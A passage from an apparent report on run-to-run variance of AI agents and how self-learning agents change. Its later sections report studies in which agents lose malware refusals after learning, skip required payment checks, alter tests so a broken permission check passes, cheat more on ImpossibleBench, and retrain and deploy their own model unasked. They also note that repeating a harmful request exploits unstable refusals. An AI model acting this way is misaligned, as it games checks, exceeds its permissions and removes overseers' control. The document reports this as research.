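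$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

A task adds most to the variation in an agent's score between runs when the agent solves it half the time, and adds nothing when the agent always succeeds or always fails. If Qwen3-32B had the same 23.9% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.4, which fits an agent that solves some tasks nearly always and others almost never.

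Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread for any of the agents, and for some it grew. The standard deviation for Qwen3-32B in nano-agent rose from 0.7 points to 1.2. The setting only delayed the first difference between two runs. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature zero, still within about the first 1% of the trajectory. After that, the runs have different contexts, so one can solve a task that the other fails.

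In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to `Paginator`, a component of the web framework Django. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

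One of the models also did much worse at temperature zero. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model find solutions. Devstral-2 showed no clear effect, solving 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero. Lowering the temperature to make an agent predictable may therefore eliminate a third of its successes without making its results steadier.

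More runs make the average more precise. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, testers need about nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point improvement, and 36 for a one-point improvement.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two agents can have the same average score and very different rerun variance. Suppose one refund agent always handles the same half of the complaints correctly and gets the other half wrong, while a second has a 50% chance of handling each complaint correctly. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. But the chance of handling a complaint correctly five times in a row, pass^5, is 50% for the first and 3% for the second. The chance of at least one success in five attempts, pass@5, is 50% for the first and 97% for the second.

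Testers estimate both measures from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $m$ runs of a task, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $m$. Testers then average over all tasks. For a complaint that the agent handles correctly in 8 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.47. Every choice contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 1.

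DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (success in all five) of 15.5%. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the chance that five attempts at a task include both a success and a failure. It was 37% for this agent and 27% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent, which had a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

A high pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can run the tests on five attempted repairs and keep one that works. An agent handling a customer's broken kettle gets only one attempt, and the shop cannot take back wrong refunds, so the shop needs a high pass^k for a large k.

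### How the runs differ

Success rates omit much of the variation between runs. For example, two runs may both refund the kettle, but one checks the order before issuing the refund and the other afterwards. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures four kinds of consistency, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares across runs | How to calculate it |
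|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Success or failure | $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ for each task, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed |
| Trajectory consistency (distribution) | How often the agent takes each kind of action | One minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of proportions |
| Trajectory consistency (sequence) | The order of the actions | One minus the average number of edits that turn one sequence into another, divided by the longer sequence's length |
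| Resource consistency | Cost, time and number of calls | $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean |

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task has an outcome consistency of 1, as does one that fails in all five. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36. The first version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, so that version's outcome figures are too low. The corrected formula gives slightly high scores when there are few runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score zero, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five results can never split evenly and often split four to one.

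Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it.

Outcome consistency was modest for all the models, and accuracy had improved much faster than overall reliability, which also includes how well an agent copes with a reworded request. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. Some agents also score as consistent partly because they repeatedly fail the same tasks. On Princeton University's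 tracker, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds only 16.7% of the time but has a higher outcome consistency than ten of the others.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a somewhat different pattern from 1,140 trajectories of six models on 19 tasks. Its agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the inputs, such as a search term. Runs with different tools or a different order were more likely to fail, while variation in the inputs was mostly harmless. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Rabanser and colleagues found more consistency on τ-bench, where the agent has a short list of permitted tools, than on GAIA, where it can go anywhere on the web. Some of the variation on GAIA may come from the web pages themselves.

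### Refusals that change with the seed

Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also depend on chance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 such requests to four small models (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

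Between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. Those figures combine the effects of seed and temperature. When only the seed changed, an average of 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. Many flips were between refusal and partial help, which matters less than a flip to full compliance. Counting partial help as a refusal lowered the overall share that flipped from 24.9% to 11.4%.

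The labelling model also added some noise. Larsen checked 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 had given exactly the same answer five times, and the labels still differed for 9 of them. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero were therefore measurement errors. The same check on Llama 3.1 found one such case in 643.

When refusals depend on chance, an attacker can benefit from repeating a request. In cases where a model complied at least once in its 20 answers, an attacker would need a median of two attempts. A safety test that sends each request once would record many of those requests as refused. The experiment doesn't show how often larger models switch between refusing and complying.

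### Whether stronger models vary less

The newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, released in the first half of 2026, give little reason to expect more capable models to be more consistent. Princeton University's results pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show that accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5% between the two models, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors.

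Later tests point to a real improvement in some models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or refunding part of an order. Software checked the final state of the company's records, so an agent that sent a polite reply but updated the wrong order would fail.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | If one attempt succeeds, chance that the other 19 do too |
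|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

The last column divides the second figure by the first because pass^20 tends to rise with accuracy even if an agent becomes no more consistent. GPT-6 Astra solved fewer tasks on average than the older GPT-5.4, but there were far more tasks that it solved every time. Kimi-K3 had almost the same average as GPT-6 Astra but was much less consistent. Some of the variation comes from the simulated customer, whose replies can also differ between runs.

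GPT-6 Astra was also relatively consistent on other benchmarks. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests data analysis, its pass@k and pass^k stayed close together over ten attempts at yes-or-no tasks, while those of GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B spread far apart. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests how agents handle software incidents, GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 59.0% and a pass^5 of 32.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 had 54.0% and 26.7%, and its predecessor Claude Opus 5 had 35.7% and 9.3%. Opus 5.5 was more accurate and more consistent than Opus 5, since its pass^5 was about half of its pass@1, compared with about a quarter for Opus 5. But *Incident-Arena* has only 20 tasks, and its figures combine several reasoning settings, which adds to the variation.

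The amount of variation also depends heavily on the tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports three runs of Claude Opus 5 with the same setup on 45 programming tasks. The model solved 35 or 36 tasks each time, and pairs of runs had different outcomes on a task in only 4.4% of comparisons. On the 17 engineering tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the same model had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1%. Neither result gives a general rerun variance for Claude Opus 5.

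More reasoning before the answer seems to make correct answers more repeatable. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra at different effort settings. The model answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts (pass@4) at both the lowest and the highest effort, but the share it answered correctly in all four attempts (pass^4) rose from 90.7% to 97.5%.

A strong model's score on a single task can vary a lot between runs even when its overall score barely changes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran agents five times on programming tasks and gave partial credit. The average standard deviation within a task was 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score, because unusually high scores on some tasks offset unusually low scores on others. A company that tracks only the overall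 score would therefore miss variation that matters to a customer who depends on one task. A programmer might still prefer the less consistent Claude Opus 5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, because it earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Some of the strongest models of late 2026, most clearly GPT-6 Astra, therefore vary less from run to run than earlier ones. Not every capable model has improved in this way, and none of these agents comes close to repeating all of its successes on long business or programming tasks.

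### What the reset hides

These experiments can identify causes because the agent keeps nothing between runs. Li and colleagues, for instance, restore the company's records before each attempt and keep every attempt in a separate session. If testers change only one thing, such as the kernels or the temperature, they can attribute any lasting difference in the spread to that change.

The same reset hides any learning. If a saved copy of the refund agent escalates the kettle complaint in all 20 reruns, testers cannot tell whether the agent used to pay the refund.

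Letting the agent keep its notes between runs would not by itself make learning visible in the results, because pass@k and pass^k are calculated as if every run had the same chance of success. An agent might succeed in 8 of its first 10 runs, store a useful lesson, and succeed in all of the next 10. An agent that does not learn and has a steady 90% success rate would, on average, also succeed in 18 of 20 runs.

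## Experiments that compare an agent before and after it learns

To find out whether an agent has learned to escalate complaints about kettles, testers have to give the same complaints to both the current agent and its earlier version. The difference between the two versions' average results shows how much learning changed this copy of the agent, but it is weaker evidence of what learning usually does.

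Suppose testers follow $H$ separate learning histories, test each resulting agent $M$ times and test the original agent $M_0$ times, always on the same tasks. Their estimate of the mean shift then has a variance of

$$\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/M}{H} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{M_0}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the original agent's rerun variance. If $H$ is 1, the whole of the history variance $\tau^2$ remains. In the earlier shortcut example, about half the copies had found the shortcut after seven tasks, so a tester who followed a single copy would report either a rise of about 14 uses or no change, when the average rise was about 7. Even three copies would all give the same answer about a quarter of the time.

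### Learning that raised success

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal assistants improve with experience. It has 26 groups of related tasks. In an early session, for example, the user might state a rule or correct an old one, and a later session tests whether the agent applies it without a reminder. The software clears the conversation between sessions, so the agent can use only what it saved. The researchers ran the later tasks with and without the saved material, and kept the prompts, tools, grader and seed the same.

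With Hermes Agent as the surrounding software, all seven models scored higher when they had access. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 gained the most, from 0.51 to 0.75, and MiniMax-M2.7 the least, from 0.53 to 0.66. Learning helped most with remembering facts and applying corrections, and less with repeating procedures. The gain also depended on the surrounding software. When MiniMax-M2.7 ran in four existing frameworks, its score rose by 0.12 or 0.13 in three of them but fell by 0.08 in Agent-Zero, mainly because the agent became worse at recalling facts.

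Many of these tasks depend on something the user said earlier, so an agent without its notes can only guess. The gains show that agents can use what they save, but are probably larger than they would be on tasks where notes are helpful but not essential. *More Memory, Worse Agents* reports results on such tasks, which cover simulated household chores, online shopping and school science. After ten rounds of practice, agents that stored their trajectories solved 53.5% of new tasks, averaged over three models, compared with 40.6% for agents without memory.

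SE-Agent, a programming agent that distils strategies from its past attempts, also improved. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that it solved 46% of 50 SWE-Bench-Verified problems before storing any strategies and 60% after three rounds of storing them. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points on all 500 problems. That is equivalent to about 4.7 points on 50 problems, or about 6.7 points for the difference between two runs. The 14-point gain is about twice as large, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

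### Misevolution by four routes

The same strategies made SE-Agent less safe. Shao and colleagues call this misevolution, meaning that an agent's own learning changes it in unintended and harmful ways. They looked for it in memory, weights, workflow and tools.

To test the effect of memory, SE-Agent was given 160 requests to write malicious software before and after it learned strategies from fixing ordinary bugs. It refused 159 requests (99.4%) before learning and 87 (54.4%) afterwards. The number of successful requests rose from 1 to 33. In the other 40 cases where it didn't refuse after learning, the agent wrote code that did not count as a success, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in working malware.

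Part of the fall may be unrelated to what the agent learned. Before learning, the prompt only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, it also included encouragement to use experience from successful tasks, followed by the stored text. A version with equally long but irrelevant notes would show how much of the change comes from the longer prompt, but the comparison doesn't include one.

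A separate memory test used records of past successes. Each of its 40 cases gave the model six records of earlier interactions and a new request. In one case, a customer asks only what the exchange policy is. In the records, refunds succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining the policy succeeded 2% of the time, where success means a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100. The agent refunds the customer's latest order. The seven models behaved inappropriately in an average of 71.8% of cases with the records and in none without them.

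The models differed widely. In a run that human judges also checked, the automated judge counted 39 inappropriate responses for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. In a similar case, Claude Sonnet 4 went against the records and told the user to call emergency services. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the test shows how models respond to misleading experience, but not whether an agent would accumulate it.

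Shao and colleagues studied changes to weights in four Qwen2.5 models that had trained themselves with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents programming tasks, solves them and learns from the results. On 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the model. One 7-billion-parameter model refused 31.3% of malware requests before this training and 0.6% after it. The researchers found nothing harmful in the invented tasks. When they instead trained the same model to imitate its correct solutions, it became even less safe, so the loss of safety does not depend on training by reward.

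The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for a better sequence of model calls. It started from a single call and arrived at three attempts followed by a step that picks the best one. Accuracy on programming tasks rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The last step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could be the most harmful one. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time. But the test used a temperature of 0.1, at which repeated attempts should be much alike, so other changes in the workflow may have contributed.

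The evidence on tools is harder to interpret because the test has no "before" measurement. Agents did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the code as a tool. They then did a similar task with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive that tries to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe, about half of them because the saved tool was vulnerable. An agent without a saved tool might have made the same mistake when writing new code for the second task.

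### What the mitigations achieved

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each of the first three routes. They told the agent with memory to treat its notes as references and decide independently. They trained the self-trained model further on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. In the last step of the workflow, they added an instruction to avoid unsafe solutions.

| Route | Success on its own tasks, before and after learning | Safety measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
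|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | 46% → 60% | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B base model) | 64.8% → 74.4% | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | 81.6% → 93.3% | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The extra training recovered most of a small loss, but the two added instructions recovered only about a quarter of much larger losses. The memory instruction lowered the rate of inappropriate actions in the test with past successes from 71.8% to 51.4%, and SE-Agent's success rate on programming problems stayed at 60%. A warning helped more with tools that an agent takes from the internet. Without a warning, Qwen3-235B refused to package 7% of projects with hidden malicious code. It refused 69% when the prompt included an instruction to check for danger.

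Later studies also found that usefulness and harm often rise together. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents with and without learning in 3,435 attempts each. The learning agents completed more tasks in all but one combination of model and type of learning, but they had 1,105 safety failures, compared with 833 for the agents without learning. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), agents that learned skills became more useful in 15 of 21 settings and more willing to do harm on malicious tasks in 17. A successful trajectory can contain both a useful procedure and an unsafe step, and the agent saves them together.

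*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became less safe when they stored only records of carrying out harmful tasks. Storing records of refusals made them safer but less useful.

### Lessons applied in the wrong place

A correct stored lesson can still do damage in a different task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues tested this with 105 invented work tasks in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026). In one task, the agent's memory records that the user likes to skim novels. When the agent then has to merge a large product catalogue, it sets the data-checking tool to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

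Dabas and colleagues avoided the problem in the SE-Agent comparison by also having each agent do the task with neutral memories of similar length and detail, so the presence of memory alone could not explain the difference. With neutral memories, 5% to 12% of the critical settings changed for the worse, depending on the model, compared with 38% to 83% with memories of an irrelevant preference. Some of the effect came from words that the memory and the tool shared, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between tasks to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

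The researchers also scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% as having settings that might drift. They could induce drift in 42 of 50 sampled flagged tools and 3 of 50 sampled unflagged ones. These rates imply that about 14% of all the tools could be made to drift, although the researchers were deliberately searching for memories that would cause it in each tool.

A language model invented the preferences in these tests. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own notes. An agent did a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. In a new session, the agent faced a serious task with a hidden problem, such as a payment run to an unverified account. With no memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1% of cases. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did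 so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

The same happened with a work procedure. Agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated tests for code that was itself correct. They were then given correct tests that were failing because a safeguard, such as a permission check, was broken. Claude Sonnet 5 responded in 3% of cases without memory, and 82% with its notes, by altering the test so that it no longer caught the fault. On ImpossibleBench, a separate benchmark that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes from such repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%.

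Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, was not reliably safer. Its ImpossibleBench result rose only from 18% to 19%. But after users complained that feedback had missed their errors, its notes led it to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lesson that helps an agent can harm it after the service it uses changes. In an early task, the user explains that priority 4 is the highest on a task list. The agent succeeds at the next task if the service still works that way, but if the service has silently reversed the scale, the agent marks an urgent task as unimportant and reports that the work is done. Across six models and four changes of this kind, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with valid experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%.

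Agents with experience had largely stopped checking the documentation before acting, and at most 6% of their runs searched it even when it contained the answer. Telling agents with outdated experience that the service had changed raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. Instructing agents to look at the stored result and correct it raised the success rate to 91%, or 69% where the documentation was incomplete, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

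Xu and colleagues also tested whether it matters who writes the experience. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 46% of tasks when they had done the earlier task themselves. When the researchers had written the record of the earlier task and included a step that checked the result, agents copied the check and succeeded in 88%. Hand-written memories, like those in the refund test above, can therefore give quite different results from memories an agent forms itself.

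### Stored rules and the records behind them

Agents that store general rules often do worse than agents that store only records of what happened (trajectories). In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, agents that stored only trajectories solved 53.5% of new tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored rules and summaries and 49.3% for agents that stored both rules and trajectories.

The proposed explanation is error reproduction. Suppose the refund agent stores the faulty rule that kettle complaints need a human. It escalates the next ten complaints, and the software saves the trajectories. When the agent later looks through its records for lessons, it sees ten escalations that ended without trouble and writes the same rule again, even if it can't see the original rule.

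The paper's alternative is an agent that writes guidance for each task and then discards it, which averaged 59.9%. Llama 4 Scout solved 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded its guidance, 26.7% when it kept the guidance, and 29.3% with no memory. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next lost only 3.3 points by keeping its guidance. These results are good evidence that keeping rules can hurt performance, especially with a weak model. The evidence that errors in earlier rules lead to errors in later ones is an association, so other explanations remain possible.

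Safety tests show the same pattern. Liang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 disabled correct tests in 82% of cases when given its notes, but in under 1% when given the raw transcripts of its test repairs instead. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found more unsafe actions when agents used skills distilled from harmless work than when they used the original trajectories.

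A likely reason is that summaries leave out the circumstances. For example, a user's waiver of confirmation during one clean-up was recorded in the note as not wanting to be asked. Across five Claude models, 69% to 94% of such notes stated a standing rule. But raw records are not always safer. When the later task was a batch of similar decisions that included one harmful item, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either summaries or raw records. How broadly a note was worded also did not reliably predict the agent's behavior, so reading the notes is not enough to find the dangerous ones.

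### An agent that retrained its own model

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose how the agent would learn. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a coding agent that made this choice itself. The agent and an application it maintained both used the same model, which ran on the organisation's own computers. The researchers told the agent that the application was giving users wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, retrained it and put the new version into service, though nobody had asked it to take any of these steps. Future copies of the agent would also run on the new model.

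Agents were more likely to propose retraining if they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely if there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even without any hint in the task, but they completed the whole process less reliably. Irregular also showed that such retraining could remove a learned refusal and make the model absorb sensitive information and repeat it later. The agent could change itself permanently in this way even if its operator had switched off its memory and considered it frozen.

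### How many learning histories the studies ran

The number of learning histories varies greatly, and it is often one or none.

| Experiment | Learning histories behind each result | Length of each |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, SE-Agent | 1 | Three rounds on 50 problems |
| Shao and colleagues, self-trained models | 1 for each original model | A full training run |
| Shao and colleagues, records of past successes | None (the researchers wrote the records) | – |
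| Dabas and colleagues, main test | None (a language model wrote the memories) | – |
| Xue and colleagues | 3 | A sequence of related tasks |
| *More Memory, Worse Agents* | 3 | Ten rounds of practice |
| Liang and colleagues, test repairs | 6 | Ten sessions |
| Liang and colleagues, skipped confirmation | 120 | One session |
| Xu and colleagues, main test | A new one for each trial | One task |

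The experiments tested either many very short histories or a few long ones. Liang and colleagues' 120 sessions show that their result doesn't depend on one unlucky note, but a deployed agent may store hundreds of notes that affect one another. In the longer tests, differences between runs can be as large as the effect being measured. Xue and colleagues' improved version of Hermes Agent gained 0.15 from its experience (standard deviation 0.06 over three runs), while the original gained 0.13 (standard deviation 0.04). They did not treat the difference as a stable improvement.

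Shao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 or 0.1 in most of their tests, so random sampling during the test is a poor explanation for the fall from 159 refusals to 87. The low temperature does not rule out the effect of earlier chance events that decided which strategies SE-Agent stored. Xu and colleagues still found large effects at a temperature of 0.7, so the influence of stored experience does not depend on a near-zero temperature.

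Most of the harmful results also come from stress tests. Dabas and colleagues revised each scenario over four attempts to get as much drift as possible from GPT-5.2, and kept the version that produced the most. Liang and colleagues designed their serious tasks to expose harmful effects. These tests show what can happen, but the rate in ordinary use also depends on how often similar situations arise. An agent that acts unsafely in 80% of staged payment tasks would act unsafely in 0.8% of all its tasks if one in a hundred resembled the staged ones and the rest were harmless.

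One long experiment shows why a single history is hard to interpret. Shao and colleagues had a customer-service agent serve simulated customers for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. It was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it came to associate refunds with good ratings. The agent might have become unsafe right away if it had granted that refund in round 5, or might still have tested as safe after 100 rounds if it had never granted it.

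## Experiments that repeat the whole learning process

Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent became unsafe after granting a single refund between rounds 50 and 60. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to send many copies of the original agent through the same 100 rounds and compare the results. Such repeats are rare. Of the 171 results that Zeng and colleagues collected from nine papers on self-improving agents, only six averaged over more than one learning history, and none came with an estimate of the spread.

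### Three passes through the same web tasks

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of memory on three benchmarks of web-browser tasks. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of ordinary websites, such as a shop and a map service. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that also involve pictures, and SCUBA has 267 tasks in software for managing customer records. An agent running on GPT-5-mini at temperature 1 worked through each benchmark's tasks once, storing lessons as it went. Ye and colleagues repeated this three times for each kind of memory, always in the same task order, and ran an agent without memory three times.

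With Agent Workflow Memory, the agent turns its successful trajectories into short procedures and receives all of them in later tasks. With ReasoningBank, the agent writes up to three general lessons after each success or failure, and the software retrieves the most relevant ones for the next task.

The three benchmarks cover 12 kinds of task, which gives 24 comparisons between an agent with memory and one without. The standard deviation of the success rate was higher with memory in 17 comparisons (more than 50% higher in 11 of them), lower in five and equal in two. On tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, the success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

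Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If memory had no effect on the spread, and the scores followed a bell curve, the measured standard deviation would still be more than 50% higher with memory in $1/(1+1.5^2)$, or 31%, of comparisons. That is about 7 of the 24, so the observed 11 is only modest evidence that memory increases the spread. Three more runs on WebArena strengthened this evidence a little. Over all six runs, ReasoningBank had the larger standard deviation in five of the six kinds of task. The effect was weaker with other models. The spread rose in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

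Ye and colleagues scored the agents while they were still learning, so the spread in scores combines rerun variance with the effect of different memories. On GitLab tasks, the standard deviation over six runs was 1.5 points without memory and 2.8 with ReasoningBank. If rerun variance was the same in both cases, a rough estimate of the effect of different memories is a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.8^2 - 1.5^2} = 2.4$ points.

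### The order of the tasks

WebArena's default order runs roughly from easy to hard. In two of the task lists that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the early tasks but under 40% of those after number 150. Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks into two new orders and ran each kind of memory three times in each.

| WebArena tasks | No memory | ReasoningBank, default order | ReasoningBank, shuffle 1 | ReasoningBank, shuffle 2 |
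|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 812 | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Shopping | 45.8% | 52.8% | 42.4% | 44.4% |
| GitLab | 53.9% | 59.3% | 45.7% | 46.3% |
| Reddit | 69.5% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points over the agent without memory, which is too little to distinguish from noise with three runs. In the shuffled orders, it lost 4.5 points on average. The largest change was on GitLab tasks, where success was about 13 points lower in the shuffled orders than in the default one. On those tasks, runs in the same order had a standard deviation of at most 3.3 points, so the order of the tasks mattered much more than the random draws within a run.

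An easy start may help because the agent fills its memory with lessons from successes before it reaches the hard tasks, but Ye and colleagues did not test which early tasks made the difference. The effect also varied. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders than in the default one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on WebArena, it gained 2 points in the default order and lost 1 in the shuffled order. The comparison uses the same runs without memory for every order, which is fair only if earlier tasks make no lasting changes to the websites.

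The shuffled runs also weaken the case that memory increases the spread. In the full results for WebArena and VisualWebArena, the standard deviation was higher with memory in only 17 of 36 shuffled comparisons, about what chance would produce. Shuffling had a much clearer effect on the average than any effect of memory on the spread.

Customers don't arrive in order of difficulty. If two shops installed the same refund agent and received the same complaints in different orders, one agent might improve while the other got worse.

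### A fallback that became a habit

The route planner on WebArena's map website sometimes failed to load. In one task, the agent had to check whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The planner showed no route, so the agent took the coordinates of both places from the page's web address and used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere, to get 21.7 km. It multiplied this by 1.3 to estimate the distance by road, tried several driving speeds and answered yes, with a likely time of 20 to 40 minutes.

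The grader checked only whether the answer contained "yes", so the agent received full marks. The agent then stored the lesson that, when the route planner fails, a reliable fallback is to calculate the straight-line distance from the coordinates and multiply it by about 1.2 to 1.4. This method is good enough for a question with at least 20 minutes to spare, but it would often fail on one that asks for the exact driving time.

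Ye and colleagues then counted how often the word "haversine" appeared in the lessons that the agent retrieved during later tasks. The agent first stored the method at different points in different runs, apparently by chance. The earlier it did so, the more often it retrieved the method afterwards. The shortcut example follows the same pattern.

This is partly because an early lesson has more tasks left in which to appear. But the habit could also reinforce itself, because the estimate sometimes produced a correct answer and the agent could then store another lesson recommending it.

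Token sampling was only part of the cause. The website also had to fail, and the model had to respond by calculating a distance instead of reloading the page or giving up. On map tasks in the default order, ReasoningBank had an average success rate of 48.6% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, compared with 53.2% and 1.3 points without memory. The haversine lesson may explain some of both differences, but nobody repeated the runs with that lesson deleted, so how much it contributed is unknown.

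### Better information about the task

Many other bad lessons arose because the feedback showed that the agent had failed but not why. In one shopping task, a user with a jaw-clenching problem asked to see something that could help. The intended answer was a mouth guard from the shop. The agent gave medical advice without opening the shop, failed, and stored a lesson about asking patients for their symptoms first. In another task, the agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day. The grader expected "0" and marked the answer wrong, so the agent stored the advice to look for purchases under other accounts.

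Some lessons were sensible but useless in a browser test. The agent told itself to connect directly to a site's software, which the test did not allow, or to ask the user for confirmation, though no user was there to reply. An agent following the second lesson could wait until its time ran out.

Ye and colleagues gave ReasoningBank three kinds of extra information when it wrote its lessons: the grading criteria with the score on each, a record of which clicks and entries had failed, and an instruction to leave out strategies that the test did not support. Together these raised success from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other, and did not lower it in the default order. In both shuffled orders, the agent still did worse than an agent without memory. Poor information therefore explains part of the loss, but the cause of the rest is unknown. Companies could easily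 supply the record of failed clicks, but a customer's request rarely comes with grading criteria.

### Measuring the two variances separately

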